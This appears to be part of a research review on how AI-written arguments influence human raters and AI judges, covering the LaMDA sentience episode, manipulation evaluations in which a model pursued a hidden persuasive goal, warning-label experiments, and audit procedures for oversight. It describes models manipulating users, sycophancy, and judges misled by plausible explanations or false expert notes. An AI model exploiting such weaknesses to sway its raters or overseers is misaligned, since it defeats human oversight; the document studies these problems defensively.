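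LaMDA had learned from a huge amount of human writing, which is full of people describing their needs and fears, so it could have produced these statements whether or not it was sentient. That made them weak evidence either way.

Lemoine's questions also helped shape LaMDA's answers to him. Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, and it said no. Lemoine explained that it had told Tiku what she wanted to hear, because she had never treated it like a person. The same explanation applies to his own conversations with LaMDA. A chatbot that adapts to its user can confirm opposite beliefs for different testers.

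Lemoine noticed some of LaMDA's influence on him. He openly said that it had changed his mind about the third law, and he could point to the exchange that had most impressed him. But he seems to have underestimated how much he had shaped the evidence. He also told Tiku that he had concluded as a priest, not as a scientist, that LaMDA was a person, and had then tried to prove it with experiments.

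Other people who examined the conversations were not convinced. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, read a shortened version of the document and saw a computer program. Reading a transcript may be less persuasive than taking part in the conversation, but Mitchell had also warned about this kind of illusion before, so we can't tell which factor explains her reaction.

### Do developers test for manipulation?

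Google DeepMind now tests its models for harmful manipulation, which it defines as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

Participants discussed a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal of promoting one side. They told one version to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and told another not to deceive people. A comparison group read cards that were also one-sided. The table shows how many people who initially leaned the other way switched to the promoted side.

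| Subject | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy conversations, 30% of messages from the version told to manipulate contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 9% from the other version. Yet the two versions were about equally effective at changing people's minds. An evaluator who counted only manipulative messages would therefore miss much of a model's influence.

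The published questionnaire asked participants whether the chatbot had been "balanced and objective" and whether its main priority had been to help them decide. These questions measure participants' awareness of the model's slant and motives, but the questionnaire did not ask whether the model had changed their minds. In the policy and investment conversations, average ratings for balance were between 3.5 and 3.7 out of 5, so participants leaned towards calling a model with a hidden goal balanced. The average rating was about 2.5 in the supplement conversations, where the model was least effective.

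Other developers also discuss manipulation or related subjects in public documents. Akbulut and colleagues cite examples from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, including Anthropic's 2024 work on measuring how persuasive its models are. But discussing the subject doesn't mean that a company runs comparable tests. Outside the companies, AISI has run dozens of studies of AI influence with more than 80,000 participants.

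Manipulation can be difficult to recognise. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to find manipulative messages. On clear examples, its verdicts matched those of experts 95% of the time. On a harder set, experts' agreement with the model was only slightly better than chance, and their agreement with lay raters was no better than chance. Red-teamers who look for manipulation have to judge similar cases while the model is trying to persuade them.

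## Do warnings, better procedures or AI judges protect the verdict?

Some warnings reduce the influence of model-written text, but others lower people's trust in a chatbot without clearly reducing its influence on them. Better rating procedures can measure that influence even when they don't prevent it. Plausible explanations and false notes also sway AI judges.

### Do warnings work?

In their second co-writing experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, Dolan reports. Opinions in both groups shifted as much as they did without a warning.

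Other papers tested warnings in different settings. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that always treated their behaviour as justified. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), Americans discussed politics with a model that was trying to change their minds. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT corrected people's economic misconceptions, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing.

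*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used a simulated medical task rather than arguments. Participants classified 60 tissue images by whether dark or light cells were more common. A fictitious AI system labelled each image and always mislabelled one type of sample.

| Experiment | People | Warning | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
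| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | 1,097 | The assistant is (or was) biased | Before or just after writing | No reduction in the opinion shift |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 2,610 | "This chatbot is AI, not human" | Throughout the chat | No detectable effect |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Same study | The chatbot may agree with you "even when you are wrong" | Throughout the chat | Less trust, no reliable change in influence |
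| Orchinik and Rand | 3,208 | Models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may give one side | Before the chat | Opinion change fell by 48% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | 2,144 | ChatGPT's training data favour the other party | Before the chat | Persuasion fell by 23% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Same study | Similar, plus political details about OpenAI's chief executive | Before the chat | Persuasion fell by 28% |
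| Vicente and Matute, first | 175 | 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong | Before the task | 13% errors where the AI was wrong, against 29% unwarned |
| Vicente and Matute, second | 198 | AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | Before the task | 17%, against about 30% |
| Vicente and Matute, third | 243 | Same as in the second | Before the task | 32%, against 35% |

The second row agrees with the trolley study, in which most of the advice's influence survived disclosure.

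### How strong is the evidence?

Orchinik and Rand report the largest reduction in persuasion, 48%, but its size depends on the calculation. The 48% is an average of percentage reductions across topics and persuasion strategies. In absolute terms, the warnings reduced opinion change by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, while people without a warning moved by 8.4 points on average. Dividing 2.1 by 8.4 gives a reduction of only about a quarter. These two averages weight the two studies differently, so the result doesn't correct the 48%, but "about half" is not a precise figure.

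The warnings may also have worked better than these percentages suggest. The model argued against the initial view of anyone with a clear opinion, so some of the 8.4 points is probably regression to the mean. A warning wouldn't reduce that part, so it removed a larger share of the real persuasion. The comparison between warned and unwarned people is still sound, because people were randomly assigned to get the warning or not.

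The evidence that labels fail against sycophancy is weaker than the title of Ibrahim and colleagues' paper implies. Their two explicit labels lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, a statistically significant effect. The labels also lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, but these effects were not significant. Because the effects are all similar in size, the experiment doesn't clearly show that labels change how people see the chatbot more than they reduce its influence.

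The researchers decided in advance to call a label ineffective only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For people's belief that they were in the right, the researchers could rule out only improvements larger than about 0.2. The experiment also had no non-sycophantic chatbot for comparison, so it can't show what share of the influence the labels removed. If sycophancy had raised this belief by 0.4 standard deviations, a reduction of 0.2 would be half the effect, similar to the reduction Orchinik and Rand report. The results are clearer for people's willingness to apologise or make amends, which hardly changed under the strongest label.

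Vicente and Matute's third experiment is the most informative of the three because it included people who worked without the AI system. These people made errors on 4% of the samples that the system would have mislabelled, compared with 32% for people who had its help and a warning. The warning therefore prevented almost none of the harm while the system was on.

The researchers then switched the system off. Error rates on the same type of sample were 15% for people they had warned, 24% for people they hadn't, and 6% for those who had never had the system's help. This suggests a warning may help stop people from carrying a model's mistakes into their later work, although the difference between 15% and 24% was not statistically significant.

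Over 80% of the participants who used the system in the third experiment said they had noticed errors, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They still followed the system on many samples they could have classified correctly alone.

Vicente and Matute also recommend telling people how often a system is wrong rather than how often it is right. In the first experiment, people who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than people who read "80% correct" (13% against 20%), but chance could easily explain that difference.

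### Why do the results conflict?

The task format may partly explain why the results conflict. People in a conversation can argue back, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found that those who received the stronger partisan warning wrote more and were more argumentative. Someone using a writing assistant has nobody to argue with, and the suggestions become part of their own essay, which they may trust even if they distrust the assistant. But Ibrahim and colleagues also used conversations, and their labels had no reliable effect on influence.

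Opinions about oneself may also be harder to protect than opinions about policy. Ibrahim and colleagues' labels didn't make people feel any less understood or cared for by the chatbot, and sycophancy may work through those feelings. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that people may accept a general warning but assume it applies to others. But the difference between personal and policy opinions can't explain the co-writing result, because those warnings failed on questions of policy.

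A warning that mentions an intent to persuade may work better than one that mentions only bias. Orchinik and Rand told people that models can have motives beyond giving accurate information. Earlier persuasion research suggests that people resist when they recognise such a motive. The sycophancy labels described a tendency but didn't suggest that anyone wanted to mislead the user.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's lighter warning doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because it reduced persuasion by 23% even though it described ChatGPT's bias as possibly inadvertent. It also said that the bias favoured the other party, and it worked better than a general notice that AI systems may be biased. Perhaps people resist a text when they think it is biased against their side, whether or not the bias is intentional. In Orchinik and Rand's second study, though, telling people which side the model would argue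 for didn't make the general warning more effective.

The timing of warnings doesn't seem to explain why some work and others don't. Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that a warning might need to appear alongside the biased text. But Ibrahim and colleagues kept their labels on screen throughout the conversation and found no reliable effect, while Orchinik and Rand's warning worked even though people saw it only beforehand.

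Some of the apparent protection may also come from participants trying to please the researchers. A warning about manipulation hints at what the researchers hope to find, so participants may report a smaller change of opinion. One of Orchinik and Rand's studies included a decision about which of two charities should receive $100. That decision is harder to explain as an attempt to please, but it was only one of five items in the overall score.

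All of these explanations rest mainly on comparisons between experiments that used different models, tasks and measures. The co-writing experiment and the medical task may be closest to a rater's situation, because in both, people produced work with a model's suggestions in front of them. Neither experiment gives much reason to rely on a warning. Raters also know they are supposed to look for mistakes, so a general reminder that AI systems make mistakes might add little.

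### More discerning or just more sceptical?

A warning could make people better at telling good arguments from bad ones (higher discriminability, in signal detection terms) or just less willing to accept any argument (a higher criterion).

DiGiuseppe and Robison provide the best evidence that warnings can weaken good arguments too. They instructed ChatGPT to be truthful and to argue for the consensus among academic economists. Among people who had strongly believed a misconception, 34% of those who saw no warning completely reversed their view, compared with 22% of those who saw the stronger partisan warning.

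The researchers told Republicans that ChatGPT's training data leaned left and told Democrats that it leaned right, using factual information in both warnings. Someone can therefore turn either group against an accurate argument by choosing which facts to put in a warning.

Orchinik and Rand can't show whether their warning made people more discerning, because they chose political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides. They found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI and take this as a sign that the warning's effect was targeted. But someone can trust AI as much as before and still reject a particular good argument.

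Vicente and Matute's first experiment looks more encouraging, because warned participants followed fewer wrong recommendations and made no more errors than unwarned participants when the AI system was right. But the task was so easy that people could ignore the system and still get nearly every sample right, which raters can't do when they are unable to check an answer on their own.

Plain scepticism does more harm the more often the model is right. Suppose 90 of 100 outputs are correct, and a warning leads a rater to reject an extra 10% of the correct outputs and an extra 10% of the wrong ones. The rater then catches one more mistake but rejects nine more correct outputs. An overseer deciding whether an AI agent may delete a company's records might accept that trade, but a developer collecting training data probably wouldn't.

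### Recording a verdict first

Instead of warning raters, a developer can have them judge an output and record their verdict before they read the model's argument. They could then decide whether to revise the verdict. The developer would have a record of the original verdict, so raters wouldn't have to remember it.

Having people answer before they see advice reveals the advice's influence but doesn't prevent it. In one of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people gave an answer, saw an AI system's answer and could then change their own. They changed 33% of their answers when the system disagreed with them and 0.3% when it agreed. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first, and many still gave up a right answer after seeing wrong advice.

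The developer can keep both verdicts. The first is more useful as an independent check on the model, but the second may be more accurate if the model is usually right, as it was for those doctors.

Even first verdicts may lose their independence over time, as Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces and Vicente and Matute's third experiment suggest. Developers could guard against this by collecting some first verdicts from people who haven't been working with the model.

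### Hiding the model's justification

A developer could also hide the model's justification altogether. The evidence that this helps human judges is weak, since neither Zhu and colleagues nor Palod and colleagues found that people judged clearly better without the justification.

If only the model's reasons are hidden, raters still see its recommendation, which was enough to sway people in the trolley follow-up. Under a stricter procedure, raters would answer the question themselves without seeing the model's answer, and software would compare the two. This prevents the model's answer from influencing raters, but they lose any help it could have given. Recchia and colleagues' small comparison group worked this way and was no more accurate on average.

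Neither version works well when the argument is part of what the rater has to judge. A rater can't assess an essay on immigration policy without reading its case for a policy. The argument is easier to separate out in red-teaming. In the earlier example of the toxic chemical, a second person could rate the severity of the instructions without seeing the model's remark about textbooks.

### Adding items with known answers

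Developers can check raters by mixing in outputs that they already know to be right or wrong. This gives the raters' hit rate *H* and false positive rate *F*. If the other outputs are similar, the developer can then estimate how many of them are correct:

share correct = (approval rate − *F*) / (*H* − *F*).

In the earlier example, a model's approval rose from 60.5% to 72.5% after RLHF. The formula gives (60.5 − 41) / (80 − 41) = 50% before training and (72.5 − 65) / (80 − 65) = 50% afterwards, so the developer would see that approval had risen without any gain in accuracy.

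When raters are easily misled, a small error in the measured false positive rate can change the estimate substantially. If a small batch of test items gave a false positive rate of 62% instead of the true 65%, the formula would give 58% rather than 50%, and the developer would mistake the error for progress.

The incorrect items in a screening test also have to be as convincing as the model's real mistakes. Passing a trial round did not protect Wen and colleagues' evaluators. A test built from an older model's obvious errors may be a poor predictor of how well raters will handle a newer model's subtle ones.

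Someone must also know the right answers. A developer can check programs by running a long series of tests that raters don't have time to write. But there may be no right answer to plant when raters are judging whether a joke is offensive.

### An audit that doesn't rely on self-reports

A developer can measure how much arguments influence raters without asking the raters or knowing which outputs are right. In ordinary rating work, this audit uses the random assignment described at the start. For each output, a model writes one argument for approving it and one against, and software randomly picks which one a rater sees.

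As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there are 200 raters in each group. Of those who read the argument for the output, 62% approve it, compared with 48% of those who read the argument against it. The estimated influence is 14 points. The standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 200) ≈ 0.049,

so the 95% interval extends about 10 points either way, from about 4 to 24. By the same arithmetic as in the trolley experiment, a 14-point gap means that the arguments changed at least 7% of verdicts on average.

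If all 400 verdicts concerned one output, the result would apply only to that output. Spreading them over many outputs would be better, with each rater reading arguments for some outputs and against others. Verdicts from the same rater or about the same output tend to be similar, so the calculation would then have to allow for that.

Including some outputs already known to be right or wrong would show whether the influence is harmful. If arguments for approval raise acceptance of right and wrong outputs equally, they aren't helping raters tell the two apart. If they raise acceptance mainly of right outputs, hiding the arguments could make verdicts worse.

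The audit can also test whether a protection such as a warning works, but this requires far more data. Suppose a warning would halve the influence from 14 points to 7. To have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction, the developer would need about 1,550 verdicts in each of four groups, or about 6,200 in total. Schroeder and colleagues collected more annotations than that for one study, so a company that buys ratings in weekly batches should be able to afford it.

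The audit's result depends on how strong the arguments are. If a model writes a strong case for its own output and a weak one against it, the audit measures the difference between the effects of those two texts, not the largest effect persuasion could have. A third group that reads no argument would show how much each text shifts the verdict.

Some raters will read misleading arguments during an audit, so the developer should keep their verdicts out of the training data. Those raters deserve to be told afterwards that the arguments were misleading, but telling them may not undo the effect, since debriefing didn't in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' study.

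### Do AI judges escape the problem?

Developers who replace human judges with AI judges may not avoid human weaknesses, because explanations can sway AI judges in much the same way as they sway people.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images, including medical scans and charts. They changed the explanations but not the answers. Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42% of wrong answers and 23% of right ones. With a plain justification, those rates fell to 30% and 13%.

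On average, the judges' criterion fell by about 0.4, while their discriminability didn't clearly change. Irons and colleagues found the same pattern in people. Overall accuracy can change little even when the criterion shifts, and here it fell by less than two percentage points.

Deliberately persuasive arguments worked no better than plain justifications. Generic text that didn't address the question made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. To persuade the judges, an explanation therefore had to fit the answer but didn't have to be right.

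These judges answered only 52% of the questions correctly themselves. Knowing the answer reduced the problem, but on a set of easier questions, 93% of which they answered correctly, persuasive arguments still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, resisted the arguments in the main test, but explanations did sway Luna on another set of questions.

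Hiding the explanation helps AI judges catch errors but also makes them reject more right answers. Cai and colleagues also tried keeping the explanation and changing the judges' instructions. Telling ten of the judges to be conservative raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25% relative to the rate with explanations alone. Telling them to answer the question themselves first raised it by 13%. The results varied widely between models, and one became slightly worse at catching errors when told to be conservative.

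AI judges can be misled even when they can investigate for themselves. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four models that could run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. The researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's. Depending on the judge and the task, the note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. Even a hedged remark from someone who claimed to have only skimmed the work overturned about 10%.

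In most of these reversals, the two Claude models had gathered the right evidence and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note. They were more likely to defer after longer investigations. Difficult cases could explain both the longer investigations and the reversals, so investigating longer may not have made the models more vulnerable.

The note differs from an argument by the model under test, but such an argument could influence what the note says. For example, a model's fluent explanation could persuade a red-teamer that a failure was harmless, and an AI judge could then defer to the red-teamer's comment. Notes claiming success were usually less effective than notes claiming failure, although the reverse was true for one set of programming tasks.

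A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of mistaken verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. Whether the instruction helps overall therefore depends on how accurate the judge is without the note. A judge that would be right on 80 of 100 cases without the note would be right on about 72 with it, and on about 78 with both the note and the instruction. If the judge would be right on fewer than about 58 cases without the note, adding the instruction would make it less accurate. These figures are probably optimistic, because Brown and colleagues wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would see.

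Neither study included the strongest models now available. More capable judges may resist influence better, but Brown and colleagues found no sign of this among their four judges.

AI judges do have one practical advantage over people, who can't forget an argument after reading it. A developer can run the same AI judge on the same case with and without the explanation, several times if its answers vary, to see which individual verdicts the explanation changed. The developer can then send those cases to a person who hasn't read the explanation. The comparison won't catch a mistake that the judge makes both times, which is a particular risk when the judge and the model under test have similar training.
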